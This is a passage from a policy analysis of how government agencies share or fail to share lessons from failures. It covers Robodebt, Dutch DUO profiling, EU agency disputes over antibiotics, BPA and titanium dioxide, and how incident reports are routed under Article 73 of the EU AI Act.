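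The National Anti-Corruption Commission concluded in *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) that a general manager at Human Services had intentionally misled Social Services while the two departments were preparing the Robodebt Cabinet proposal in 2015. It also found that a senior Social Services official had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. It cleared four other people of corrupt conduct. It referred nobody to prosecutors, because key admissions were inadmissible in a criminal trial. Nobody could have followed Rose's procedure at these points, because the officials who knew most were misleading the people who asked.

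### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal and DUO

The Dutch tax administration paid parents an allowance towards childcare. For years it wrongly treated thousands of parents as fraudsters, often over small mistakes in their paperwork, and demanded the whole allowance back, which could mean tens of thousands of euros. One input to the model that scored applications for risk was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. A parliamentary inquiry published its report, *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented Injustice"), in December 2020, and the government resigned the following month. In 2021 the Dutch Data Protection Authority fined the tax administration €2.75 million for unlawful and discriminatory use of nationality data.

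Throughout the scandal, another Dutch agency was using a risk profile that discriminated without any data on nationality. DUO, which pays student grants, gives more money to students who live away from their parents. From 2012 it ranked these students by the risk that they had lied about where they lived. *Brief van de Minister van Onderwijs, Cultuur en Wetenschap* (2024), the education minister's letter to parliament, lists the three criteria that raised a student's score: being younger, being in vocational education and living close to their parents. Staff worked down the list from the top, looked for further grounds for suspicion, and sent inspectors to students' homes.

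Inspectors visited about 26,800 students between 2012 and 2023 and recorded misuse in roughly a third of cases. Adult children of Turkish-Dutch and Moroccan-Dutch parents live closer to their parents on average than the children of parents without a migration background, so the criteria are not as neutral as they look. Random samples from 2014 and 2017 showed that age and type of education were poor predictors of misuse. Distance had some predictive value, but only for certain distances and only among students in higher education.

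In June 2023, journalists reported that lawyers had put the share of students accused of this fraud who had a migration background at 97.6%, according to Algorithm Audit's *Kwantitatieve en kwalitatieve analyse CUB-proces*. Students who hire a lawyer are not a random sample, but the figure led the education ministry to order DUO to select students for checks only at random. The ministry also commissioned PwC's *Onderzoek Misbruik Uitwonendenbeurs*. PwC had no data on individual students' backgrounds, so it used the make-up of their neighbourhoods instead. It found that DUO had checked students from neighbourhoods with many migrant families more often than the risk profile would predict.

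In March 2024 the minister apologised for indirect discrimination, meaning that an apparently neutral rule had put one group at a particular disadvantage. According to the ministry note *Beantwoording Kamervragen van het lid Soepboer (NSC) over de discriminerende vooringenomenheid*, newer data suggested that the bias was stronger than the consultants had thought and also affected the home visits. Computable reports that the Data Protection Authority also judged DUO's use of the algorithm discriminatory and therefore unlawful. The government set aside €61 million to compensate students.

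After the childcare scandal, parliament asked the government to find and clean up contaminated data. The education minister, Dijkgraaf (2023), confirmed to MPs that this search had covered DUO's algorithm. When they asked why it had then taken journalists to expose the problem, he referred them only to the progress reports on the search. The search may have been suited to the previous scandal, since DUO's profile contained neither a nationality field nor a secret blacklist. The scandal's broader lesson, to measure whom a system actually selects, would have applied to DUO as well.

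The search was one of several missed chances. The minister acknowledged that warnings of possible bias between 2010 and 2022 had not led to proper action. DUO and the ministry had not applied the framework for testing risk profiles that the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights published in 2021. Ministers had also made the criteria public in a letter to parliament before the checks began.

Some MPs believed that a harmful practice had spread between the two schemes more easily than the warning about it. They suggested to Dijkgraaf that an earlier minister had modelled the student grant checks on the childcare system, and they complained that students had to prove where they lived. Dijkgraaf did not confirm the connection and left the question to the investigation.

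### Why the warnings did not travel

Michigan and Australia had a common-mode failure in Toft and Reynolds's sense, since both averaged income to infer when people had earned it. Michigan published its explanation on 3 May 2017, less than a month after Glenn's report and two and a half years before Robodebt ended. Neither Holmes's overview nor the 57 recommendations of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) shows that anyone in the Australian government looked at Michigan or any other foreign system. Dijkgraaf mentioned no foreign case either when he answered MPs' questions in July 2023.

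Michigan's experience would probably not have changed the minds of officials who already had legal advice against averaging and were concealing it, but it could have helped people outside the two departments. Glenn recommended rechecking a sample of cases. Michigan had already done this and had published the result four months before he reported. An ombudsman who knew that 93% of a comparable sample had been wrong would have had a strong reason to insist on a test before the scheme resumed. Welfare groups and tribunal members could also have cited the figure.

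The lesson could spread within the United States. The Department of Labor oversees every state's unemployment programme, so it could disallow averaging. A centre run jointly by the department and the association of state workforce agencies reviewed Michigan's procedures, and the state hired the former head of Utah's unemployment programme to lead its own. No organisation connected Michigan with Centrelink in the same way. Because the lesson was to avoid a practice, there was also no new programme for visiting officials to see.

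Australian officials already had general advice about automation at home. In 2017 the Commonwealth Ombudsman cited a guide to automated decisions from February 2007. Several of the Royal Commission's recommendations deal instead with how knowledge moves within one government. Holmes wanted the two departments to share legal advice wherever their work overlapped and to tell senior officials about important tribunal decisions. She also wanted the tribunal's successor to publish significant social security rulings, and the law to require departments to help the Ombudsman. If these rules had applied in 2017, the tribunal's rulings would have been far harder to ignore.

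### The Dutch coordinating unit and algorithm register

The Netherlands responded to its scandals by giving one regulator the task of monitoring algorithms across sectors. Since 2023 the Dutch Data Protection Authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens) has had a Department for the Coordination of Algorithmic Oversight, which publishes regular risk reports for ministers, companies and other regulators. The authority's *Algorithmic Risks Report Netherlands* (2023) sets out the department's scope, which ranges from a single fixed algorithm to neural networks. This breadth matters because DUO's profile involved no machine learning, so a unit that watched only for AI could have missed it.

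The authority opened its investigation into DUO after the press reports, according to DutchNews.nl's *Privacy watchdog investigates alleged student finance body bias* (2023), so the unit did not discover the problem. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens has since tried to draw wider lessons, and its *AI & Algorithmic Risks Report Netherlands* (2024) has a chapter on profiling and random samples. An agency can check its profile against a random sample, and DUO's own samples eventually exposed the weakness of its criteria. In July 2024 the authority warned that government bodies were still widely using discriminatory algorithms. DutchNews.nl (2024) reports that the authority criticised the benefits agency UWV as well as DUO.

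The government had launched a public register in December 2022 where public bodies describe the algorithms they use. Dijkgraaf said it should contain every algorithm relevant to citizens by 2025, but in mid-2023 it had no entry on student finance. An entry might not have helped much, because DUO's criteria had been available to parliament for more than a decade, and readers could not tell from them which students would get a visit. A register would be more useful to other regulators if agencies also had to publish whom each system selected and how often it was right.

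There are some signs that the lesson moved within the Dutch government. An annex from the education ministry (Ministerie van Onderwijs, Cultuur en Wetenschap) shows that the ministry wrote a list of points for its other agencies. In an answer published by the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, the government cited DUO when it advised great restraint in using type of education as a sign of risk. A technical agreement on how to test profiling algorithms is now available, according to the government's Digital Government site. The site also announced new audit reports on the register in October 2026.

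It is much harder to find a regulator in another sector that opened a case or changed a rule because of the unit's reports or the register. The unit's sixth report, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Rapportage AI & Algoritmes Nederland* (2026), covers recruitment, so it may eventually influence how labour inspectors work. When the report came out, the authority expressed concern about slow progress on standards, registration and the design of supervision, according to MLex's *Speed up AI Act implementation, Dutch data watchdog urges government* (2026). The unit can describe a common weakness to other regulators, but its reports do not oblige them to act on it.

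### Australia after the Royal Commission

Australian agencies heard about the Royal Commission's findings quickly. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet prepared a release-day summary for agency heads and the Ombudsman. The findings also reached at least one regulator in a different sector, APRA, which supervises banks and insurers. APRA's website has an overview of the report, *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), but it does not show that APRA changed how it treats automated lending or insurance decisions.

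The employment department, DEWR, planned to respond to the recommendations through a working group of volunteers from across the department. DEWR was also responsible for a separate automated system that penalised job seekers for missing their obligations. In August 2025 the Ombudsman reported that this system had unlawfully cancelled almost 1,000 people's income support between April 2022 and July 2024. A change in the law had given officials discretion over whether to cancel a payment, but the software kept cancelling payments automatically. In both cases the software did not follow the law, although this system did not use averaging. The cancellations continued for a year after Holmes published her report.

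The National Anti-Corruption Commission noted in 2026 that the government had implemented Holmes's recommendations on the budget process and on how agencies respond to the Ombudsman, which address the concealment that the Commission had investigated. Her two main recommendations on automation were weaker. They asked the government only to "consider" a consistent legal framework for automated decisions and a body to monitor and audit them. iTnews' *Gov considers automated decision-making laws* reported that the government promised to do so. That promise did not commit it to creating either the framework or the body.

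An opinion article in The New Daily (April 2026) complained that nothing had changed on the framework or the audit body. Carney, a former tribunal member whose earlier article had helped to persuade another member that averaging was unlawful, gives a more mixed account of the reforms made or planned since Robodebt in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*. He thinks they offer individuals better protection and have some untested potential against systemic harm, but argues that they do little about the deeper causes. The New Daily's article also describes current programmes in which an automated assessment decides what support people get, and a reviewer who disagrees can only order another assessment by the same system. If that description is right, those programmes lack a clear path to review, the first safeguard Holmes listed for automated decisions.

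## How EU agencies share findings, and when they disagree

The Dutch unit that monitors algorithms writes for regulators who are free to ignore it. The European Union's specialised agencies have had the same difficulty for longer, mostly over chemicals and medicines. In one case, three agencies pooled their data on antibiotics and found things that none of them could have found alone. In two others, the food agency warned about a substance, and medicines regulators knew of the warning but reached a different conclusion.

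### Advisers without authority over each other

An EU agency is a public body with its own director, staff and founding law. It is separate from the European Commission, which proposes and enforces EU legislation. The EU has more than thirty agencies, and most work in a single field. The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) assesses risks in food, the European Medicines Agency (EMA) evaluates medicines for people and animals, and the European Centre for Disease Prevention and Control (ECDC) tracks infectious diseases.

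All three mainly give advice. EFSA's scientists estimate how much of a substance people can safely eat, and the Commission and national governments decide how to act on that estimate. EMA's experts judge whether a new medicine should go on sale, and the Commission grants the licence. EMA has more influence in practice, since the Commission regularly follows its opinions, according to an AFP report carried by Medical Xpress (2023). A few agencies make binding decisions, as the aviation agency does when it certifies an aircraft. But neither EFSA nor EMA can order the other to change a limit.

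The agencies need each other because their subjects overlap. An antibiotic given to a chicken is a veterinary medicine, the bacteria that survive it are a food hazard, and the person they infect is a patient. So agencies sit in on each other's working groups, sign cooperation agreements and run joint projects. The legal basis for this has often been weak. At a 2018 meeting of national food authorities, a German delegate complained that there was no clear framework for aligning EFSA's strategy with those of its "sister" agencies. According to the published minutes (EFSA, 2018), the chair replied that EFSA was gradually aligning its plans with theirs, and mentioned a proposal for a virtual agency covering health and the environment.

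### Can a network teach without giving orders?

Charles Sabel and Jonathan Zeitlin gave the best-known optimistic account in *Learning from Difference* (2008), arguing that much of the EU works through a cycle they call experimentalist governance.

1. EU institutions and national governments agree on broad goals and on how to measure progress.
2. National or local bodies pursue the goals in whatever way they think best.
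3. In return for this freedom, they regularly report their results and submit to peer review, in which others compare those results with what different methods achieved.
4. The participants revise the goals, measures and procedures in the light of the comparison.

Suppose two countries promise to reduce salmonella in hens. One vaccinates its flocks and the other slaughters the infected ones. If both measure infection in the same way, a third country can see which method worked better, and the officials with the worse result have to explain it to people who know the subject. They may find it hard to defend carrying on as before, even though nobody has ordered them to change. Sabel and Zeitlin add that cooperation can depend on a "penalty default", a rule so unattractive that the parties would rather reach an agreement than have it imposed on them.

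Critics think participants cooperate mainly because of the threat. Tanja Börzel, in *Experimentalist Governance in the EU: The Emperor's New Clothes?* (2012), argues that such cooperation generally depends on a "shadow of hierarchy", meaning that someone could legislate if the participants failed to agree. R. Daniel Kelemen and Andrew Tarrant, in *The Political Foundations of the Eurocracy* (2011), are more sceptical. They argue that governments tend to deliberately choose weak, loose networks over strong agencies when they disagree about who will bear the costs of regulation.

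Sabel and Zeitlin's argument implies that shared findings should change what people do even when nobody can compel them, while their critics' arguments imply that findings should matter mainly when backed by a law or a credible threat. The antibiotics case gives some support to both views.

### Antibiotics on farms and in hospitals

Bacteria exposed to an antibiotic can become resistant to it, and doctors and vets use many of the same drugs. Three agencies held between them the four kinds of data needed to find out how far farms contribute to resistant infections in people. EMA's *Contribution to the 3-yearly JIACRA reports* (2026), an internal procedure for the Joint Interagency Antimicrobial Consumption and Resistance Analysis, sets out who collects which data.

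| Data | Held by | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Antibiotic use in people | ECDC | A network of national authorities |
| Resistance in bacteria from people | ECDC | Two networks, one for severe infections and one for infections from food and water |
| Antibiotic use in food animals | EMA | Sales figures, and more recently records of actual use |
| Resistance in bacteria from food animals | EFSA | Monitoring that EU law requires of each country |

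The agencies had not collected their data for a joint analysis, and the datasets did not match. ECDC counted daily doses per 1,000 inhabitants, while EMA counted the weight of drugs sold. The human samples came from sick patients and the animal samples from healthy animals at slaughter. To compare antibiotic use, the analysts converted doses into milligrams of drug per kilogram of estimated body weight. For example, if a country's people weigh 500 million kilograms in total and take 60 tonnes of antibiotics in a year, the figure is 120 mg/kg. The total weight of a country's livestock is estimated differently, so the agencies advise caution in comparing the human and animal figures.

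*ECDC/EFSA/EMA second joint report on the integrated analysis* describes the first report, which covered 2011 and 2012, as the world's first analysis of this breadth. The first report compared antimicrobial use in people and food animals, and farmers and doctors each had reason to say the other used more. According to *EMA and EFSA Joint Scientific Opinion on measures to reduce the need*, use was lower in food animals than in people in 15 of 26 countries, higher in eight and about the same in three. *Third joint inter-agency report on integrated analysis of consumption of antimicrobial agents* (2021) records that average use in animals then fell below average use in people for the first time in 2016–2018.

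The fourth report, *Antimicrobial consumption and resistance in bacteria from humans and food-producing animals* (2024), puts average antimicrobial use in 2021 at 92.6 mg/kg for food animals and 125.0 mg/kg for people. Use in animals ranged from 2.5 mg/kg in one country to 296.5 mg/kg in another.

The most useful results concerned particular drugs, because the connection between farms and patients differed from one to the next.

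- For a group of cephalosporins that doctors use against serious infections, resistance in severe human *E. coli* infections was linked only to human use, once the analysts had put all the factors into one model.
- For aminopenicillins, the family that includes amoxicillin, use in animals was linked to resistance in animal *E. coli*, which in turn was linked to resistance in severe human infections.
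- For fluoroquinolones, use in poultry was linked to resistance in poultry *Campylobacter*, a common cause of food poisoning, and that was linked to resistance in the same bacteria from people.

A health ministry worried about cephalosporins should therefore look first at its hospitals, but for *Campylobacter* it should talk to the ministry of agriculture. None of EFSA, EMA or ECDC could have reached this conclusion from its own figures alone. In Rose's terms, the agencies had built a model of how the problem works before anyone proposed a remedy.

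The evidence is statistical and compares whole countries, so it cannot show that a given farm's drugs caused a given infection. Countries where people take a lot of an antibiotic also tend to give a lot of it to animals, which makes the effects of human and animal use hard to separate. Changes over time help somewhat. Between 2014 and 2021, 20 countries significantly reduced total antibiotic use in food animals, and ten of them also had a significant rise in the share of animal *E. coli* that every tested drug could still kill.

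EU law had changed by then. *Regulation (EU) 2019/6 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2018) forbids farmers to use antibiotics routinely or to make up for poor hygiene or husbandry. It also requires governments to send figures on sales and use to EMA, which must analyse them with other agencies. A companion regulation made the joint report compulsory at least every three years. The EU later set 2030 targets of cutting use in food animals by 50% from its 2018 level and use in people by 20% from its 2019 level. The Council of the EU's *Council Recommendation on stepping up EU actions to combat antimicrobial resistance* proposed the target for people.

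The joint reports can explain only part of the improvement. Use in food animals fell by 44% between 2014 and 2021, before the ban on routine use took effect in January 2022. But the Commission had proposed that law in 2014, before the series of reports was properly under way, and several governments had already put pressure on their farmers. The reports supplied a shared set of figures and a running check on whether resistance fell after use was cut. That is a fair example of what Sabel and Zeitlin describe, and for the first decade countries gave EMA their sales figures voluntarily. But the Commission had asked for every report, and legislators later made the sales reporting compulsory, so the critics could reasonably say that authority was present from the start.

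EMA's *New data on antimicrobials sales and use in animals in the EU* reports that sales for food animals rose by 5% in 2024. This could mean that the long decline is slowing or reversing, or it could reflect stockpiling or disease outbreaks. The fifth joint report on antimicrobial consumption and resistance should make the cause clearer. Its working group has a rotating chair, currently held by EFSA, and planned no meetings after October 2026 because its work was nearly complete, according to the minutes of EFSA's *10th Working Group meeting on Joint Interagency Antimicrobial Consumption and Resistance Analysis* (2026). The European Environment Agency has also been attending the group's meetings.

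### Bisphenol A

Bisphenol A (BPA) is a chemical used in hard plastics and food can linings, and small amounts pass from these into food. It can also get into medicines from their packaging or manufacturing equipment. In April 2023 EFSA sharply lowered BPA's tolerable daily intake, the amount a person can consume every day for life without appreciable risk. BeverageDaily's *'Bisphenol A in food is a health risk'* (2023) reported that Germany's Federal Institute for Risk Assessment (BfR) disagreed and derived its own figure.

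| Who set the limit | Per kilogram of body weight per day | For a 70 kg adult |
|---|---|---|
| EFSA, 2015 (temporary) | 4 micrograms | 280 micrograms |
| BfR, 2023 | 0.2 micrograms | 14 micrograms |
| EFSA, 2023 | 0.2 nanograms | 0.014 micrograms |

A microgram is 1,000 nanograms, so EFSA's limit had fallen by a factor of 20,000. EMA did not accept the change. The two agencies explained in a joint document (EMA, 2023) that they disagreed mainly over what counts as harm.

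Toxicologists distinguish an apical endpoint, the harm itself, such as asthma or infertility, from an intermediate endpoint, a change in the body that may lead to it. EFSA based its limit for BPA on an intermediate endpoint from one study, a higher percentage of Th17 cells in the spleens of mice whose mothers had been exposed to BPA during pregnancy. These immune cells play a part in inflammatory diseases such as psoriasis. EFSA judged from the evidence as a whole that the increase was an adverse effect, converted the mouse dose to a human one, and divided it by further factors to allow for uncertainty.

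EMA did not dispute the measurements, but objected that no study had shown the extra cells making an animal or a person ill, and that a large American research programme had found no damage to the immune system at low doses. EFSA replied that the American programme had not looked at Th17 cells in mice. EMA answered that the effects seen in mice had not appeared in rats. The agencies also disagreed over EFSA's next most sensitive finding, that exposed mice had fewer egg follicles. EMA saw no proof that this would make a woman less fertile.

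Both agencies accept that an intermediate change can be enough to set a limit. EMA wants direct evidence from the studies themselves that the change causes the disease, whereas EFSA accepts a causal link if the combined evidence makes it likely. They differ largely because they get their evidence from different sources. A company that wants to sell a medicine has to submit studies that follow agreed protocols and laboratory standards, so EMA can insist on them. EFSA was reassessing a substance already present in food across Europe, with no applicant to send it studies, so it reviewed published research. Under EMA's standard, much of that evidence could support a conclusion but not determine a limit.

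One of EMA's arguments is weaker than the rest. EMA pointed out that levels of BPA in Europeans' urine were far above what the new limit would imply, and took this as a reason to doubt that such small amounts matter. But the levels would be just as high if the limit were right and nearly everyone exceeded it. EFSA concluded that this was the case, and called BPA in food a health concern for all age groups.

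The founding regulations of EFSA and EMA require the agencies to cooperate when their scientific opinions diverge. If they cannot resolve a substantive disagreement, they must present a joint document to the Commission that sets out the contested issues and the uncertainties in the data, and they must make it public. EFSA published its draft opinion in December 2021 and answered EMA's comments in an annex. The agencies met on 29 November 2022 to look for common ground. In their joint report, they concluded that their positions could not converge because their guidelines gave them different purposes, methods and definitions of an adverse effect.

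This procedure requires each agency to state the other's position in terms the other will accept, but it does not settle who is right. The Commission then has to decide, and on food it sided with EFSA. Its Regulation 2024/3190, adopted in December 2024, banned BPA from most materials that touch food, with transition periods for manufacturers. The ban does not cover the packaging of medicines.

Public disagreement also gives companies a way to attack an agency's findings. Plastics Europe, the industry's trade association, attacked EFSA's approach by noting that several competent authorities had criticised it. Agencies that expect this may prefer to settle their differences quietly or leave them unstated, and AFP described the BPA dispute as a "rare public rift". It is still better to have a procedure that informs the Commission of disagreements, even if companies can exploit it.

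### Titanium dioxide

Food manufacturers used the white pigment titanium dioxide, labelled E171, in products such as chewing gum and icing. In 2021 EFSA concluded that it could no longer consider the additive safe, because it could not rule out that the particles damage DNA. The Commission then banned it in food, with full effect from 7 August 2022.

Titanium dioxide is also used to coat tablets and capsules. According to RAPS, a professional society for regulatory affairs, the Commission kept it on the list of permitted colours for medicines only and promised to review that exception within three years, with an assessment from EMA due by 1 April 2024. Drug companies had warned that reformulating their products would be expensive.

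EMA delivered its review on time. EMA (2024) counted titanium dioxide in about 91,000 human medicines and 1,600 veterinary ones on the EU market. It found that the pigment is critical to the safety and effectiveness of many of these medicines, for example because it shields the active ingredient from light. According to Pharmaceutical Technology (2025), EMA found that some alternatives did well on particular criteria but all were inferior overall.

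The Commission decided in August 2025 to keep the exception for titanium dioxide in medicines. It reasoned that many products had no viable substitute and that a ban risked shortages affecting large numbers of patients, according to Eglovitch's *European Commission: Lack of alternatives to TiO2 precludes ban in drugs* (2025). Switzerland also bans titanium dioxide in food but allows it in medicines, according to Swissmedic's *Use of titanium dioxide in medicinal products* (2025).

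The decision also rested on a safety assessment. Precheza's *The European Food Safety Authority accepts that the risks from titanium dioxide* (2025) reports that EMA considered the risk in medicines negligible and that EFSA and the European Chemicals Agency reviewed EMA's assessment. Precheza manufactures titanium dioxide, and its headline claims that EFSA accepts that the risks are negligible, while the article reports only that EFSA reviewed the assessment. A reader who saw just the headline would think that EFSA had withdrawn its warning.

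In a separate dispute, the Commission classified titanium dioxide powder in 2020 as probably causing cancer when inhaled. EU judges annulled the classification, and the EU's highest court upheld their ruling in August 2025, according to BfR's *ECJ upholds overturning of titanium dioxide's classification as "probably carcinogenic when inhaled"* (2025). The courts could make a binding decision on that question, which no scientific agency can do for another.

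### Lessons that arrive and lessons that do not

In the benefits cases, warnings often did not reach other officials. There is no sign that Australian officials knew what Michigan had found about averaged income. In the chemicals cases, medicines regulators knew the food agency's findings in detail and gave reasons for acting differently. The rules alone would not show this difference, because in both sets of cases one regulator acted and another carried on as before.

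When a lesson has not reached an agency, the remedy is a channel such as a shared database or a duty to notify. But more sharing would not have resolved the disagreement over BPA, because the agencies had already exchanged drafts, comments and replies for more than a year. They needed someone entitled to decide, and a public account of the disagreement to inform that decision.

Regulators can be right to weigh the same lesson differently. The pigment in chewing gum only makes it whiter, so even an uncertain risk of DNA damage is a good reason to remove it. But a tablet may need the same pigment to stay effective, and a patient who cannot get the tablet may be worse off. A medicines regulator that copied the food ban would have made what Dolowitz and Marsh call an inappropriate transfer. With BPA, the agencies disagreed about the science itself, and either could be mistaken.

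A regulator can claim to have weighed a lesson that it ignored. Three signs help to tell the difference: the regulator can state the original finding in a way that its authors would recognise, it gives a reason that depends on some feature of its own field, and it says when it will look again. The Commission's treatment of titanium dioxide shows all three signs, though the companies that would have paid for a ban were among those arguing against it. Australia's Department of Human Services, which set aside tribunal rulings one case at a time without answering them, would show none of them.

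AI regulators will also need to tell these situations apart. If a hospital regulator restricts a model and a bank supervisor permits it, the supervisor may have good reasons or may not know about the restriction.

### The agencies' working group on AI

The EU agencies have a group devoted to AI. In 2018 EFSA started a grassroots project called Joint EU Forces on AI with EMA, the EU's translation centre and its intellectual property office. It led to an online community for sharing knowledge, according to *EU AI Talk*, a page from the University of Veterinary Medicine in Budapest. Verloo (2019), then head of EFSA's unit for assessment methods, described the project's aims as taking stock of the agencies' trials of AI and drawing up a plan for introducing it in their own work.

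The EU Agencies Network, through which the agencies cooperate, has since turned the community into an official working group. The EU Agencies Network's *Artificial Intelligence* lists 39 participating bodies, including joint undertakings, which are EU partnerships with industry that fund research. The group keeps an overview of members' AI projects so that they can reuse each other's tools. Every year it assesses its members' AI readiness in six areas, from strategy to ethics. It also runs talks by outside experts, shares training materials and helps arrange staff exchanges.

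EMA chairs the group and hosted its annual meeting in June 2025, which 33 bodies attended. EMA's *2025 AI Observatory report* (2026) lists topics including how to buy AI systems, the staff exchange programme, how to assess readiness, and a pilot of GPT@EC, the Commission's in-house AI assistant. Members also discussed how to comply with the EU AI Act. Separately, the agencies for medicines, food, chemicals, disease control and the environment have held joint workshops on technology since 2024, where they compare experiences of AI and look for ways to work together.

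This network serves agencies as users of AI. Its published aims, activities and agendas do not mention AI failures in the industries the agencies oversee. Members may well discuss these failures informally, and using AI can also teach an agency about regulating it. For example, an agency whose AI assistant drops a table of side effects from a summary learns that companies using similar assistants to prepare applications may have the same problem. But nobody in the group is responsible for collecting such lessons and passing them on.

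EMA has plenty to contribute. In 2025, medicine developers told it about using AI to select patients for clinical trials, predict patients' outcomes and process reports of side effects. It shares this kind of knowledge mostly with medicines regulators in other countries. EMA and its American counterpart, the FDA, have agreed on ten principles for using AI in developing medicines, separate from the 2021 list for medical devices. The two agencies also run a group on using AI to monitor the safety of medicines, with Japanese and Canadian regulators as observers.

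Suppose EMA learned that a drug company's AI was giving low priority to side-effect reports written in clumsy English. This would be a common-mode lesson for the food, chemicals and aviation agencies, because they might receive safety reports that companies had sorted with similar language models. EMA could raise it with its American counterpart the same month, in a group set up for the purpose. To tell the other EU agencies, it would have to bring it to a working group that mainly deals with procurement and staff skills. Here too, regulators seem to share findings more easily with foreign counterparts in their own field than with EU agencies in other fields.

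### A European agency for AI

One proposed remedy is a dedicated EU agency for AI. Pavlidis (2025), in *From the AI Act to a European AI Agency*, asks whether the EU still needs a stronger supranational body now that the AI Act has created the European AI Office, which is part of the Commission. He argues that such an agency could make policy more coherent, improve the EU's ability to assess risks and help it cooperate with other countries.

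There is a good case for filling the gap with a permanent EU body, which could at least give national authorities common definitions and a place to compare results. Besides the AI Office, the Act relies on an AI Board, a Scientific Panel, an Advisory Forum and at least 27 national authorities. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) treats this spread as a source of resilience, since several bodies could catch the same problem, but notes that in most member states some of the institutions meant to correct mistakes did not yet exist. National designs also differ, with Spain creating a single AI agency and Finland dividing the work among its existing sector regulators.

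Pavlidis adds that a stronger agency would serve the EU's aim of technological sovereignty, or less dependence on foreign suppliers. That aim could conflict with safety, because an AI agency expected to help European companies catch up could be slow to publish a finding that embarrassed one of them. To avoid similar conflicts, Britain took offshore safety away from its energy department after the Piper Alpha disaster, and the EU separated food safety advice from farm policy.

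The chemicals disputes also suggest that a new agency would not end disagreement between sectors. An AI agency and EMA could easily differ over how much evidence shows that a diagnostic model is unsafe, for much the same reasons that EFSA and EMA differed over mouse cells. The EU would then need the procedure for diverging opinions and someone to make the final decision. An agency with the power to make binding decisions would do more to settle these disputes, but governments would have to agree to give it that power, and Kelemen and Tarrant would expect them to resist wherever the burden fell unevenly.

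The antibiotics reports suggest a cheaper arrangement, in which existing bodies have a legal duty to analyse their data together on a fixed schedule. This would help most with common-mode failures. But when ECDC, EMA and EFSA began their joint analysis, they already had years of figures on doses, sales and resistant bacteria from nearly every EU country. Nobody in Europe yet has comparable data on AI failures.

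## Where an incident report goes under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act should eventually produce some of these data. Its Article 73 requires companies to report the worst failures of high-risk AI systems to a public authority, which must then tell the Commission. One rule will cover failures in hospitals, banks and recruitment, but amendments adopted in July 2026 postponed the date it starts to apply. Where a report goes also depends on the product, the kind of harm and who made the underlying model, so reports of a single fault can end up in several places.

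### What a company must report

The duty to report falls on the provider, the organisation that develops an AI system and sells it or puts it into use under its own name. Under the Act, an organisation that uses the system, such as a hospital, is a deployer. A deployer that discovers a serious incident must inform the provider first and then the authorities.

The law firm DLA Piper (2025) sets out the Act's definition of a serious incident. It is an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to one of these harms:

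- a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- infringement of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The word "indirectly" in the definition matters because many AI systems only advise people. Software may give a patient a low urgency score, but a nurse decides to leave him in the waiting room. Near misses fall outside the definition because they cause no harm. Under a rule like this, the airline crew that narrowly missed the mountain near Dulles in 1974 would not have had to report it.

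artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* gives the full text, including the time limits. They run from the day the provider or, where applicable, the deployer becomes aware of the incident.

| Incident | Latest time for the report |
|---|---|
| Disruption of critical infrastructure, or a "widespread infringement" of people's rights across several countries | 2 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Any other serious incident | 15 days |

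The AI Act sets limits of 2, 10 and 15 days for reporting an incident, but a provider must file as soon as it establishes that its system caused the incident or probably did. After a death, it must file as soon as it suspects that the system was the cause. The EU's 2017 regulation on medical devices has the same three limits, so the AI Act appears to extend that sector's rule to others.

A provider that needs more time may submit an incomplete report and finish it later, as the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) points out. The provider must investigate without delay, assess the risk and correct the fault. It must inform the authorities before its investigation alters the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. This protects evidence much as sealing an accident site does. But the provider investigates its own system's failure, whereas an independent investigator would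 examine a plane crash.

The law firm DLA Piper calls many terms in the definition of a serious incident vague, and *AI incident notification in the EU AI Act* asks how different companies could apply the threshold for "serious" uniformly. The Commission published draft guidance in September 2025 that narrows one part of the definition. According to A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents* (2025), companies would have to report infringements of fundamental rights only when they occur on a large scale. The draft's examples include hiring and credit scoring.

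Large-scale rights infringements can be hard for a provider to detect because the pattern appears only when someone compares groups of applicants. The Dutch student finance agency's checks discriminated for about a decade before the ministry acknowledged it. The reporting deadline starts when the provider becomes aware of an infringement, which gives it little reason to look for one. The Act also requires providers to monitor their systems after sale, which should help if providers examine results by group, but the Commission's guidance on monitoring plans is not due until September 2027.

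### What the authorities do next

The report goes to the market surveillance authority, the national body that checks products already on sale, in the country where the incident occurred. The authority has seven days to take appropriate measures, which under general EU product law can include ordering a recall. That may be enough time to stop a dangerous product from doing more harm, but rarely enough to find out why it failed.

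If the incident infringed fundamental rights, the authority must then inform the national bodies that protect those rights, such as the equality body and the data protection authority. These bodies can ask the authority for documents about the system. Since July 2026 the Act has specified that the authority must obtain the documents from the company if necessary, and that the authority and these bodies must cooperate. National authorities must also immediately notify the Commission of any serious incident, whether or not they have acted on it.

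Article 73 does not require an authority to inform a regulator in another sector whose companies use the same component.

### One flawed model in three products

Suppose a company supplies an AI system that reads documents, and nobody has noticed that its model skips sentences in translated letters. Three firms build the system into their own products. A device maker uses it to read referral letters and decide how soon a hospital should see each patient, a bank uses it to score loan applicants from their paperwork, and a recruitment firm uses it to sort CVs. The European Commission's *AI Act* page gives credit scoring and CV sorting as examples of high-risk uses, along with safety components of products, such as AI in robot-assisted surgery.

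A man dies on the waiting list because the software skipped the sentence about his chest pain. A bank refuses loans to immigrants whose foreign income it overlooked, and employers reject immigrants whose degrees the summary left out.

| What happened | Report under Article 73 | First authority to know |
|---|---|---|
| The patient died | None; the device maker reports under medical device law | The medical device authority |
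| Patients with translated letters waited longer than others | Yes, as a rights infringement | The authority the country has chosen for devices |
| The bank refused immigrants loans | Yes, as a rights infringement | Normally the financial supervisor |
| Employers rejected immigrants | Yes, as a rights infringement | The authority for hiring tools, which differs by country |

The equality body would hear about all of these except the death, which might be the strongest reason to act quickly. It could be the first office to hold three reports of the same fault, but it might treat them as separate cases of discrimination. Unless each report named the shared component, its staff would have no reason to connect a case at a hospital with one at a bank.

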